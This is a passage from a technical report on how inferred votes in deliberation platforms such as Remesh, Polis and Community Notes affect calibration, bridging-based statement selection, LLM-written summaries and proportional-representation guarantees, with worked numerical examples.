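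They also define the completed matrix as containing only agreements and disagreements, so all their models have to round. This could explain part of the poor hit ratios, and why more votes did not improve them. More votes may give a more reliable estimate that someone has a 60% chance of agreeing, but 60% still rounds to agreement. If so, the problem is structural, as they suspect, but easy to fix for any model that produces probabilities. Recalculating the hit ratios with averages instead of rounded votes would show how much of the error comes from rounding.

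Remesh's published descriptions differ on whether agreement percentages are averages of probabilities or counts of votes. Bilich and colleagues average the probabilities. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the 2025 account of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, describes a completed matrix of ones and zeros from which Remesh calculates each group's agreement. Remesh's current help page also describes Percent Agree as a count. Konya, Schirch and colleagues say that the overall and group percentages in their 2023 policy process came from a completed matrix, but they don't say whether its entries were probabilities or votes.

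If two dialogues used different methods, the same opinions could produce 60% in one and 100% in the other, which could confuse anyone comparing results over time. Platforms could avoid this by stating the method beside every percentage.

### Calibration

Averaging works only if the probabilities are about right. A model is calibrated if, among all the votes to which it assigns a 70% chance of agreement, about 70% turn out to be agreements, and likewise for every other probability. In symbols,

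*P*(agree | prediction = *q*) = *q*.

To check this, an analyst sorts the held-out votes into bins by predicted probability, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. In each bin, the analyst compares the average prediction with the share of people who agreed. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) × |average prediction in bin *b* − share who agreed in bin *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of votes in the bin and *n* is the total.

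A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and wrong about every group. Suppose it gives 200 held-out votes a 70% chance of agreement:

| Age group | Held-out votes | Average prediction | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 70% | 85% |
| 40 and over | 100 | 70% | 55% |
| Everyone | 200 | 70% | 70% |

Analysts should therefore repeat the check for each group. This requires fewer votes than measuring consensus distortion, because analysts can pool votes on many statements. In right-to-assemble, dividing the 1,130 or so test votes among four age groups and five bins would leave about 57 votes for each combination of group and bin. The standard error would be about 6 points, small enough to detect the 15-point errors in the table but not a 5-point error.

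Pooling statements can hide a model's errors, however. In the example of two groups with opposite opinions, each group agrees with exactly half of the statements. A model that always predicts 50% is therefore perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though it is wrong about each group's support for each statement. To catch this, analysts should also divide the statements by topic, or by which group's members wrote them.

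If a model is consistently overconfident, the platform can correct its probabilities using the validation votes. A simple method converts each probability *q* into log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), multiplies this by a constant and converts it back. Suppose only 75% of the votes predicted at 90% turn out to be agreements. Halving the log-odds lowers a 90% prediction to 75% and a 60% prediction to 55%. Adding a separate constant to each group's log-odds can correct predictions that are too high for one group and too low for another.

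Multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never moves a prediction across 50%, so it improves averages but doesn't change a count like Percent Agree. No correction of this kind can give David and Ana different predictions if the model gives them the same one.

### Which groups do models predict badly?

Even calibrated predictions can be much more informative for some groups than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studied this using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two policies drawn at random from a list of 67 from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on these choices and on participants' descriptions of themselves, then used the models to predict choices that were not in the training data.

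The models were correct about 70 to 77% of the time, and more often for younger, liberal and college-educated people. They also did better than assuming that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their side of politics, so in that sense they picked up views that didn't follow party lines.

In the same study, adding predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. This doesn't contradict Lequeu and colleagues, because the tasks were different. In Brazil, the candidates' campaigns had written a fixed list of policies, and the models only had to predict which of two policies someone preferred, not whether the person would accept either one. Still, the result shows that inference can improve an estimate of what a group wants, at least when the sample is random and the options are few.

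If a model is less accurate for one group than another, it can make them appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose 90% of graduates and 90% of non-graduates support a statement. If the model correctly infers 80% of graduates' agreements and 80% of their disagreements, it will estimate their support at 74%. If it correctly infers only 65% of each for non-graduates, it will estimate their support at 62%. The results will show a 12-point gap that doesn't exist and understate support in both groups.

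The benchmark's fairness scores should detect such differences, but they are noisy. Lequeu and colleagues include only groups of at least 25 people. In right-to-assemble, 25 typical participants would have about 92 test votes. If a third of these were disagreements, the group's false positive rate would be estimated from about 31 votes, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Two groups with the same true rate of 30% could easily have measured rates of 22% and 38%, a ratio of 0.58. The equalized odds ratio compares the most extreme groups, so adding groups tends to lower it even when the model treats everyone equally.

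An overall score would also hide the differences that Lequeu and colleagues found between Eurhope's languages, because the larger language groups contribute most of the votes. If a model performed badly for all the Latvian speakers, its overall score could barely change. Some of the difference between languages may come from the embeddings, since LaBSE was probably trained on much more text in some languages than in others. But small language groups also have fewer votes, which would make prediction harder for any model.

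Problems in the data may also cause some errors. *Citizens consultations*, the collection of Make.org data that accompanies the benchmark, contains statements that someone apparently wrote to test the website. The first hundred entries include unfinished sentences, placeholder text in Latin and dozens of items marked "TEST", including all four in Swedish. Many of the genuine proposals near the top of the list also appear twice, word for word. Lequeu and colleagues may have removed the test items, since the identification numbers run to about 5,250 but the benchmark lists 4,366 statements. If they didn't, the test items would distort the results most in languages with few real statements.

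Analysts could compare STUMP with the ordinary factor model in each language to find out whether the embeddings are the problem. The factor model doesn't use the text, so if it does as badly as STUMP in Latvian, the cause is more likely to be too few votes or unusual voting patterns. If only STUMP does badly, the platform could try another embedding model, or translate the statements into a language that the current model works well in.

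## How inference errors change which statements are selected

After filling the vote matrix, the platform chooses a few statements to show the moderator or put in a report. Platforms that look for common ground use bridging, which ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, because sorting by total agreement would let the largest group's preferred statements fill the list. Bridging depends on agreement rates within each group, which are less certain than the overall rate.

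Lequeu and colleagues warn that inferred votes can create artificial consensus, where a real conflict disappears from the results, or artificial conflict, where people who agree appear divided. Which one happens depends on both the model's errors and the rule that turns group rates into a ranking.

### Three ways to score common ground

*Max-min agreement* scores a statement by its agreement rate in the group that likes it least:

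*a*_min(*s*) = min over groups *G* of *a*(*s*, *G*),

where *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used this rule on Remesh, with groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and political party. They took the group rates from the completed matrix and kept the statements with the highest scores. In their description, this roughly amounts to choosing statements with high overall agreement and a small gap between the most and least favourable groups.

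Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't need a list of groups because it learns from the votes who is on which side. It uses a latent factor model with three extra terms:

*v̂*(*s*, *p*) = *μ* + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ · *f*ₛ.

Here *v̂*(*s*, *p*) is the predicted vote of person *p* on statement *s*, on a scale where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree (on X, people rate whether a note is helpful). The constant *μ* is how readily people agree in general, and *i*ₚ is how much more or less readily this person does. The factors *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ are the positions of the person and the statement on the main divide. The statement's intercept, *i*ₛ, measures support that these positions do not explain, and the system uses it as the score.

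In the late-bus example, 90% of riders and 10% of drivers agree, so the average vote is 0.8 among riders and −0.8 among drivers. If riders have a factor of 1, drivers have −1, and *μ* and *i*ₚ are 0, the model fits both averages with an *f*ₛ of 0.8 and an intercept of 0. The intercept would still be 0 if riders outnumbered drivers four to one, although 74% of all participants would then agree. (The software also penalises large numbers, which this example ignores.)

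In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence. They consider this a weakness in fact-checking, but in a public consultation, everyone's opinion is normally meant to count equally.

Polis uses *group-informed consensus*. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page explains that the software estimates the chance that a random member of each opinion group agrees, then multiplies these chances:

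∏ over groups *g* of (*A*_g + 1) / (*N*_g + 2).

*A*_g is the number of agreements in group *g*, and *N*_g is the number of votes. Polis counts only votes that people cast, so this score contains no inferred individual votes. As in comment routing, the added 1 and 2 pull small samples towards one half, so three agreements out of three count as 80%. Because the group values are multiplied, one group united against a statement can block it, however small the group is. Three groups with 75% support each give a score of 0.42, while two groups with 95% and one with 20% give 0.18.

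The three rules can disagree even when everyone has voted on everything. The table compares three statements in two groups of equal size, leaving out penalties and smoothing:

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Max-min | Community Notes intercept | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 62% | 60% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Late buses | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |

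Max-min ranks B first because, under that rule, stronger support in one group cannot make up for weaker support in another. The other two rules rank A first because its 33-point lead in the first group outweighs its 5-point deficit in the second.

### Shrinkage and false common ground

If the organisers use max-min, B should win. But models often pull each group's estimate towards the statement's overall rate, especially when each group has cast few votes. Filling gaps with averages has this effect, and so does using a factor model too simple to represent the divide between the groups.

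Suppose the model moves each group's approval rate halfway to the statement's average. A's rates go from 95% and 55% to 85% and 65%, and B's go from 62% and 60% to 61.5% and 60.5%. A now wins, with 65% support in its less favourable group to B's 60.5%, but A's figure is 10 points too high.

A smaller distortion would also reverse the order. If *m* is the average of the two groups, *d* is the gap between them, and the model moves each rate a share *λ* of the way to the average, the estimated max-min score is

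*m* − (1 − *λ*) × *d*/2.

This gives 75 − 20(1 − *λ*) for A and 61 − (1 − *λ*) for B, so A overtakes B once *λ* exceeds about 0.26. At *λ* = 1 the gap between groups vanishes and max-min ranks statements by their average support, which bridging was supposed to avoid.

Shrinkage towards 50% distorts the ranking less. A model that correctly predicts 80% of agreements and 80% of disagreements in both groups would put A at 77% and 53%, and B at 57% and 56%. B still wins because every rate moves by the same formula. But a platform that accepts all statements above a fixed threshold would accept too few, because popular statements would look less popular than they are.

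Rounding can have the opposite effect and exaggerate a divide. If a model gives everyone in one group a 55% chance of agreeing and everyone in the other a 45% chance, rounding turns this 10-point gap into 100% agreement in the first group and 0% in the second.

Shrinkage is hard to spot from the results alone. The screen from the vaccine session on Remesh shows 11 statements with 55% overall agreement. On every one of them, agreement within each age, religious and gender group shown stays between 46% and 63%. The groups may really have been that similar, but a model that made their estimates more alike would produce the same result.

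Polis can also create false common ground by putting people in the wrong groups. Suppose there are 100 riders and 100 drivers, and a second proposal has 40% support in both camps. Its true Polis score is 0.16, compared with 0.09 for late buses. If the software puts 20 people from each camp in the wrong group, support for late buses appears to be 74% and 26%, and its score rises to 0.19. The other proposal stays at 0.16 and drops to second place. Such mistakes are most likely for people who have cast few votes, since they end up near the centre of the map.

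The number of groups also affects which statements are selected. Gelauff recalculated this number from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. One reason for the differences is that the live software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated numbers are more correct.

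An extra group can reorder the statements even if nobody changes their vote. For example, two statements might be tied, each with 70% support in a group of 100, before the software splits that group into groups of 70 and 30. If the first statement has 70% support in both new groups, the groups contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to its score. If the second has 90% support in the larger group and 23% in the smaller, the groups contribute only 0.21.

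### Why the top statement looks too popular

Picking the statement with the highest estimate favours statements with positive errors. Suppose 200 statements all have 60% support, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 200 such errors averages about 2.75 standard deviations, or 14 points, so the top-ranked statement will appear to have about 74% support. The top ten will average about 70%. They would look like convincing favourites to the organisers, even though the participants liked all 200 statements equally.

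In practice some statements really are more popular. If true support also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points around 60%, the highest estimate will average about 79%, and the statement's true support about 70%. When the spread of true support is *τ* and the spread of the errors is *σ*, the best correction is to multiply the estimate's distance from the average by

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here the fraction is one half, which lowers 79% to about 70%. A Bayesian model with the right assumptions would make this correction automatically. The correction is useful because it pulls the estimates for different statements towards one another. If a model also does this to the estimates for different groups within a statement, it can hide disagreement that the organisers need to see.

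Raw percentages from 12 votes per statement inflate the winning statement's score even more, because their typical error is about 14 points. A model that reduced this error to 5 points would bring the winner's score much closer to its true approval rate.

That benefit depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be when a model uses embeddings. Statements with similar wording get similar predictions, so if the model overestimates approval for one, it will probably overestimate the others. A top ten could then include several overestimated statements of the same idea, which a reader might take as confirmation that the idea is popular.

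### How one wrong prediction can sink a statement

Max-min scores a statement by its lowest group approval rate, so errors also push scores down, and adding groups pushes them down further. Konya, Schirch and colleagues evaluated their finished policies by reporting support in 19 demographic segments. People voted directly on those policies and every segment had at least 100 participants, so the lowest figures were fairly reliable. Using that many segments with inferred votes from a 300-person dialogue would be much riskier.

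Suppose a statement has 70% support in every segment, and each estimate has an independent error of 5 points. The lower of two estimates will average about 67%, and the lowest of 19 about 61%. The drop would be smaller in practice because each person belongs to several segments, such as one for age and one for gender, so the errors are correlated. Still, max-min scores of 61% in one project and 67% in another may differ only because the first project defined more segments.

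A bad estimate of one group's support can change how statements rank. For example, among 300 participants, 25 of whom belong to the smallest group, a statement might have 80% support in every group. If the model wrongly predicts disagreement for nine of the smallest group's 20 supporters, that group's rate falls to 44%. The overall rate falls by only 3 points, but the statement now ranks below one with 60% support in every group. Nine errors in the same direction are quite possible if the group's members resemble each other in ways the model misrepresents.

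Konya, Schirch and colleagues acknowledge that max-min is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment" and ignores how large each segment is. They propose a more flexible score, the weighted average

*R* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = e^(*α*(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^*β*,

where *a*ⱼ is agreement in segment *j*, *b* is the lowest agreement in any segment, and *s*ⱼ is the segment's share of the population. Raising *α* puts more weight on the least favourable segments, until the score becomes max-min. Raising *β* puts more weight on large segments. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, the score is overall agreement.

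A statement with 80% support in 18 segments and 44% in one scores 71% with *α* = 5 and 56% with *α* = 10, if segment size has no effect (*β* = 0). A statement with 60% support in every segment scores 60% under either setting, so it loses to the first statement at *α* = 5 and beats it at *α* = 10. A lower *α* reduces the effect of a wrong prediction on a widely supported statement, but it also makes it easier to overrule a small group that really does object. The formula treats both cases the same because the input is 44% in each.

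### Combining two lists

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, instead uses a max-min list of every statement whose lowest group rate is above a threshold. Because there were groups for age, gender, religiosity and more, the researchers worried that one low and possibly incorrect prediction about a subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the critical divide.

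They therefore made a second list with the Community Notes model. It contains statements for which the distance

√(*f*ₛ² + (*i*ₛ − 2)²)

is below another threshold. This favours statements with a high intercept and a factor near 0, meaning that they lean towards neither side. With the complete votes in the earlier table, A has a distance of 1.55, B 1.78 and late buses 2.15. The researchers then took the union of the lists, so a statement needed to appear on only one of them.

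The union of the two lists includes good statements that one list missed, but it also admits more bad ones. If each list misses 30% of the good statements and admits 5% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent, the union misses only 9% of the good statements but admits nearly 10% of the bad ones. The mistakes are unlikely to be completely independent, since both lists start from the same participants and votes. But Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe the Community Notes model as learning from votes people cast, so errors in the inferred votes should mainly affect the max-min list.

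The union helps with wrongful exclusion but not with shrinkage. If a model makes A look like common ground, A still gets onto the max-min list, and the union keeps it. The Community Notes list can also admit a statement that a small group really opposes, if that group's objection has little to do with the main divide. The union is therefore better suited to finding candidates than to choosing winners, and the peacebuilders voted on the final statements themselves.

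### Problems that complete votes would not solve

Shrinkage, inflated winners and wrong predictions about small groups would disappear if everybody voted on everything. Other objections to bridging would remain.

Revel and Pénigaud object that bridging can select statements with hardly any support. They imagine 100 Republicans who all agree on one set of issues and 100 Democrats who all agree on another. One Republican and one Democrat also agree on a couple of other issues. If each party rejects the other's positions, the party positions have a max-min score of 0%, while the positions those two people share score 1%. Max-min would therefore select the views of two people as the best representation of all 200.

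The simplest reply is to set a minimum, as the peacebuilder study did. If no statement reaches it, the organisers can report that they found no common ground. The objection also applies less to the other rules. In this example, Community Notes and Polis would both score a party position above a shared issue. The Community Notes intercept would be 0 for the party position and −0.98 for the shared issue. The Polis scores would be 0.0097 and 0.0004. The party position's Polis score is above zero because smoothing turns 0 agreements out of 100 into about 1%.

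Inferred votes would cause a different mistake here. If a model moved each group's support halfway to the average, a position with 100% support in one group and 0% in the other would appear to have 75% and 25%. It would beat the issue with 1% in each group, and the organisers would get a partisan statement labelled as common ground. They might prefer it to the correct max-min result, but they would be wrong about what the other party thinks.

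Revel and Pénigaud also suspect that Community Notes' fitting procedure pushes people towards opposite ends of the scale it learns, even when the votes show no such polarisation. If they are right, the system could reward statements for bridging a divide that it had partly created. Max-min avoids this problem by using groups that the organisers define, but the organisers may choose the wrong ones. For example, a split by age and gender will not reveal a conflict between tenants and landlords.

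Another common concern is that bridging favours bland statements. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific proposals, which could make the results too vague to base a peace agreement on. They suggest developing an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and combining it with the bridging score. Rankings could also help. The peacebuilders' call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest max-min agreement of their ten published statements, at 84%, yet they ranked it second among the five messages to residents.

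Agreement is a weak test of common ground when people agree with most of what they read. In Gelauff's Polis data, among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author, 82% received more agree than disagree votes. Organisers therefore also need to know whether a widely accepted statement would settle any disagreement.

Vote inference can strengthen the preference for bland statements. Votes on "we should treat each other with respect" are probably easier to predict than votes on a new tax. Suppose that, in all 19 segments, the bland statement has 75% support with errors of 3 points, while the tax has 80% support with errors of 8 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 19 estimates will average about 69% for the bland statement and 65% for the tax. The tax ranks lower despite having more support in every segment, because its support is harder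 to predict.

How well bridging works on real data is still uncertain. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) tested one form of it, max-min across political groups, on six questions about protest from a Remesh dialogue. Max-min left fewer participants without a selected statement they agreed with than picking the most popular statements did. When the list was short, though, it usually did worse than rules designed for proportional representation. They call bridging "a strong compromise", but note that it requires sensitive information, such as political leanings, and depends on the quality of that information.

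The researchers used Remesh's inferred votes, rounded at 50%. To check whether their findings depended on inference, they repeated the experiment on British data in which everyone in groups of five had voted on all five opinions. The public version of that data did not include political leanings, so they had to leave bridging out of this check. The check supports their conclusions about the other rules but does not show whether inferred votes made bridging look better or worse than it is.

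Hafid and colleagues also avoid the minimum when they measure how well a selection represents political groups. They use the median group, because one badly served group can determine the minimum. This makes the measure less sensitive to a single bad estimate. But with five groups, the two worst-served could have no statement they agree with and the median would not change.

Each of these rules involves a political choice about whose objections should count and how much. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a critical study of the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. The organisation itself discusses "the danger of engineering false consensus" in its guide to Polis. Better predictions would reduce that danger, but organisers would still have to justify their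 choice of rule.

### From selected statements to a written summary

Language models often turn the selected statements into the text that decision-makers read. In the 2023 policy process, GPT-4 summarised the statements with the highest max-min scores and drafted policy clauses from them. For each clause, the software then found the participant's statement that best supported it and calculated

justification = entailment × max-min agreement.

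Entailment is GPT-4's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the statement implies the clause. In one example, an entailment of 0.8 and agreement of 0.6 gave a justification score of 0.48. The software ranked the 30 to 40 clauses by this score, and the organisers chose seven to 15 of them for the first draft.

Any error in the inferred agreement carries over into this ranking. Suppose GPT-4 writes one clause from A and another from B, both with an entailment of 0.8. With the true max-min rates, A's clause scores 0.44 and B's 0.48. With the shrunken rates, A's rises to 0.52 and B's stays at about 0.48, so A's clause moves ahead despite having weaker support in one group. Multiplying entailment by agreement also makes it unclear why a clause scored low, since a faithful clause based on a divisive statement can get the same score as a loose paraphrase of a popular one.

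GPT-4 can also change the wording when it turns a statement into a clause. The clause in the example includes links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The participant's statement was that the AI should prioritise reputable medical sources and recommend consulting a professional, with no mention of links or peer review. The additions are sensible, but the 60% is the predicted agreement with the participant's statement, and nobody had yet voted on GPT-4's version.

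Konya, Thorburn and colleagues asked the language model to preserve participants' words. The model first extracted the distinct ideas from the selected statements, then wrote a polished version of each. Removing repetition makes the result readable, but it also hides the fact that six statements supported one idea and a single statement supported another. If that single statement was selected because of a prediction error, its idea could still receive its own equally polished sentence.

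Minority views can disappear both when statements are selected and when they are summarised. A bridging rule will leave out a position that only one group holds, and Hafid and colleagues cite research showing that language models' summaries of deliberations under-represent minority voices. A reader of the summary can't tell whether a view is missing because few people held it, because the model mispredicted votes on it, or because the summariser dropped it.

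The organisers of the 2023 process could see the supporting statement and the justification score beside each clause. They could have judged the clauses better if they had also seen how many people in the least favourable group had actually voted on the statement, and how many of those voters agreed with it.

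## Whether inferred votes can guarantee fair representation

Neither bridging nor ranking by total support guarantees that a large group will have a statement on the slate if others reject its opinions. To find rules that do, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, treats the choice of statements as an election. The statements are the candidates, the slate is the committee, and participants can approve as many candidates as they like. Researchers have already defined what makes a committee fair in such elections, and platforms can use those definitions.

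### Justified representation

Suppose 100 people take part and the slate has five places, one for every 20 people. *Justified representation* requires that whenever 20 or more people all agree with the same statement, at least one of them agrees with a statement on the slate. With *k* places, the requirement applies to any group of at least 1/*k* of the participants who all agree with the same statement.

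A slate can meet this modest requirement even if 19 of the 20 people agree with none of its statements. Hafid and colleagues cite research in which one or two popular statements were typically enough for a slate of eight to meet it, so the requirement did not limit the choice of the other six or seven.

For example, three people vote on statements for a slate with three places. Ana and Clara agree with more bike lanes and a car-free centre, while Ben agrees with a wider ring road and cheaper parking. A slate of bike lanes, the ring road and parking satisfies justified representation, even though Ana and Clara, who are two thirds of the group, agree with only one of its three statements.

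Two stronger conditions rule this slate out. One is *extended justified representation*, which guarantees more to larger groups. If a group makes up at least ℓ/*k* of the participants and its members all agree with the same ℓ statements, at least one member must agree with at least ℓ of the selected statements. Ana and Clara are two thirds of the participants and share two statements, so at least one of them should agree with two of the three selected, but neither does.

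*Balanced justified representation* assigns an equal number of participants to each selected statement. No group of at least 1/*k* of the participants may all approve the same statement if they all reject the statements they are assigned to. In the example, either Ana or Clara has to be assigned to the ring road or parking. She rejects both and is a third of the participants by herself, so the slate fails.

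### How eight wrong predictions can hide a group

Suppose 80 people in the group of 100 agree with at least one of the five selected statements, while the other 20 reject all five but agree that the bus should stop at the hospital. The slate then fails justified representation.

Now suppose a model predicts that only 12 of these 20 people want the hospital stop. Twelve people are too few to claim a place, so the same slate passes the test on the inferred matrix. If there are 100 statements and the model gets everything else right, it has made eight mistakes in 10,000 entries.

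Even one mistake would have been enough, since 19 people are also too few. On a related question, *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studies how much an elected committee can change when a single approval is added, removed or swapped.

### How large a group can the errors hide?

The following bound comes from a calculation done for this report, not from a published paper. Suppose a model is wrong about at most a fraction *e* of the participants on each statement, and a slate satisfies justified representation on the inferred matrix. Suppose also that a fraction *g* of the participants approve the same statement and reject every statement on the slate.

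The model can wrongly predict disagreement with the shared statement for at most *e* of the participants. It can also wrongly predict agreement with each of the *k* selected statements for at most *e*, or *ke* in total. At least *g* − *e* − *ke* of the participants must therefore still appear in the matrix as sharing the statement and rejecting the slate. The slate passed the test, so this fraction is below 1/*k*, which gives

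*g* < 1/*k* + (*k* + 1)*e*.

The slate is sure to be fair only to groups at least as large as the right-hand side:

| Wrong predictions on each statement | 3 places | 5 places | 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2% | 41% | 32% | 32% |
| 5% | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| 10% | 73% | 80% | no guarantee |
| 20% | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With five places and 2% errors, the slate could leave 31 out of 100 people unrepresented. The model would have to miss two people's agreement with the shared statement and wrongly infer ten agreements with the slate, two for each selected statement. Only 19 people would then appear unrepresented. With 20% errors the formula gives 140%, so it guarantees nothing. Adding places can weaken the guarantee, because each selected statement is another chance to mistake an opponent for a supporter.

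In sparse consultations, current models make far too many errors for the guarantees in this table to be useful. Remesh's early model got 20 to 30% of held-out votes wrong, and *e* has to cover the error on the worst-predicted statement, such as the one whose support was halved in the example by Lequeu and colleagues. The bound is more useful when people have cast most of the votes themselves. Participants in the German tax debate filled 62% of the matrix, so a model that got 20% of the remaining votes wrong, spread evenly across statements, would have an *e* of about 8%. A slate of five would then be guaranteed to represent groups of 66% or more.

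This is a worst case, in which every error falls on the same group and no two fall on the same person. Errors could instead be independent, with each prediction wrong with probability *e*. A member of the ignored group would then still appear to have a complaint if the model is right about the shared statement and all *k* selected ones, which has probability (1 − *e*)^(*k*+1). For five places, this is 89% when *e* is 0.02, so on average the test would detect any ignored group larger than about 23%. When *e* is 0.2, this falls to 26%, and a group of up to about 76% could go unnoticed.

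A sensible selection rule is unlikely to ignore a group that large. If 75 out of 100 people agree with a statement, a model that gets each vote wrong independently 20% of the time still predicts about 65 agreements, and a rule that starts with popular statements would probably select it. The slate may therefore be fair even when the test on inferred votes is too weak to show it. But real errors are rarely independent, especially among members of the same group.

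### Why random votes are not enough

Halpern and colleagues studied whether a platform could guarantee fairness using only the votes people cast. They first considered platforms that choose which votes to collect without looking at earlier answers, as Remesh does when it draws statements at random.

Suppose the slate has two places. Half the participants agree only with statement A, and the other half agree only with B and C. Each statement has 50% support, but a fair slate must include A, because B and C together leave out half the group. The platform can detect this only if some people vote on at least two of the three statements. If the three are among many others, it has to collect votes on a large share of all possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements.

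The Taiwanese Uber consultation had 197 statements, which make 19,306 pairs. Someone who votes on 20 statements covers 190 pairs, so getting 100 people's votes on every pair would take at least 10,000 participants, but the consultation had 1,921. For a slate of six statements, some cases can be resolved only by seeing how the same people voted on three statements, and covering every triple 100 times would take about 110,000 participants. For some longer slates, Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of participants must grow at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements. On Remesh, everyone writes a statement, so the number of participants grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

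These limits apply however the platform processes the votes, including when it fills in missing votes first, because the model predicts those votes from the same answers. Embeddings add information, but the wording of two statements may not show whether the same people agree with both.

Halpern and colleagues built their examples to be as difficult as possible, and real opinions are probably more regular. Factor models rely on that regularity, but any guarantee based on it holds only if the participants' opinions have the structure that the model assumes.

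### Choosing questions as the votes come in

Halpern and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive method, which uses earlier votes to choose what to ask next. It scores a slate with *proportional approval voting*. A participant who agrees with *r* selected statements contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*r*

points. The first statement someone agrees with adds a full point and the second adds half a point, so the score favours people who have little on the slate.

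To choose a slate of five, the platform starts with any five statements. It shows each new participant all five and 15 others, to measure how support for the others overlaps with support for the slate. Once enough people have voted, it estimates how much each unselected statement would raise the average score. It adds the one that would raise the score most, drops the selected statement whose removal would lower it least, then repeats the process with new participants.

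The platform can stop when no additional statement would raise the average score by 1/5 or more. If a fifth of the participants agreed with the same statement but with nothing on the slate, adding that statement would give each of them a point and raise the average by at least 1/5. So no such group can exist when the platform stops, and the slate satisfies justified representation. Halpern and colleagues prove that the same stopping rule guarantees extended justified representation.

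The platform has only estimates of these gains, so it needs enough voters to make them reliable. The number required for the guarantee grows in proportion to

*m* × *k*⁶ × log *k* × log *m*,

where *m* is the number of statements. This is far better than *m*¹¹, but with 197 statements and five places it comes to about 26 million people, before any constant factors. If the organisers accept a guarantee for slightly larger groups, *k*⁶ becomes *k*³ and the figure falls to about 200,000, though the constants also change.

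Halpern and colleagues also designed a version meant to need fewer votes. It reuses earlier votes, shows promising statements more often, and changes the slate as soon as an improvement looks likely. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each voting on 20 statements, and chose slates of five, seven and ten statements. They removed statements with more than 60% approval, because fairness is trivial to achieve when nearly everyone agrees.

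The economical version met the stopping condition in 83% of the tests. In the rest, it came close enough to guarantee that a slate of five would represent groups as small as about 27% of participants, instead of 20%. Choosing the most popular statements missed the condition in 38% of the tests, even with access to every vote. A slate that misses the condition may still be fair, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

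The contrast was sharper on Reddit data that combined a mostly left-wing forum with a conservative one. About a quarter of the voters agreed with at most one of the ten most popular comments. When the proportional method chose the comments using complete votes, that share fell to less than a tenth. The adaptive version almost met the stopping condition even though each person voted on fewer than 1% of the comments.

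These results may be optimistic because many of the simulated answers came from a factor model, and real people with unusual combinations of opinions could be harder to represent.

An adaptive platform also needs time between votes to update its questions. Flex sessions and Polis conversations allow this, but in a live Remesh session everyone votes during the same two minutes, which leaves time for only a few rounds. Adaptive questioning also lets early voters influence what later voters see. Halpern and colleagues consider instead filling in the missing votes by collaborative filtering, but think this is unlikely to provide comparable worst-case guarantees.

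### Reaching as many people as possible

In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) try to maximise coverage, the share of participants who agree with at least one selected statement. A slate with the highest possible coverage also satisfies justified representation. If 20 out of 100 participants agreed with none of the five selected statements but all agreed with the same unselected one, the slate would cover at most 80 people. At least one of the five could then be removed with the loss of at most 16 people from coverage, and replacing it with the statement the 20 share would add 20, so the original slate did not have the highest possible coverage.

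Finding the best slate can take too much computation, so a greedy method builds one by repeatedly adding the statement that covers the most people not yet covered. With complete votes, the resulting slate always covers at least 63% as many people as the best one. When votes are missing, the platform estimates how many more people each statement would cover by asking random participants about the current slate and a batch of other statements. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements, instead of its square.

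The guarantee still requires many votes. For 1,000 statements, eight places and batches of 20, the paper's formula gives about 4.3 million votes for a 95% chance of reaching 54% of the best possible coverage. (The paper prints 432,920, apparently because a digit is missing.) If 1,000 participants each voted on every statement, they would cast only one million votes, so the method saves votes only when there are more than about 4,300 participants.

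In tests on 18 Polis datasets and 100 artificial ones, far fewer votes were enough. Even with an average of one batch of 20 statements per participant, coverage was about 85 to 95% of what the same methods achieved with complete votes. Lindeboom and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong answers:

| Votes available | Wrong answers | Coverage compared with complete, accurate votes |
|---|---|---|
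| One batch of 20 per person | none | 85–95% |
| All votes | 10% | 95–97% |
| One batch of 20 per person | 10% | 70–80% |
| Five batches of 20 per person | 10% | 85–95% |

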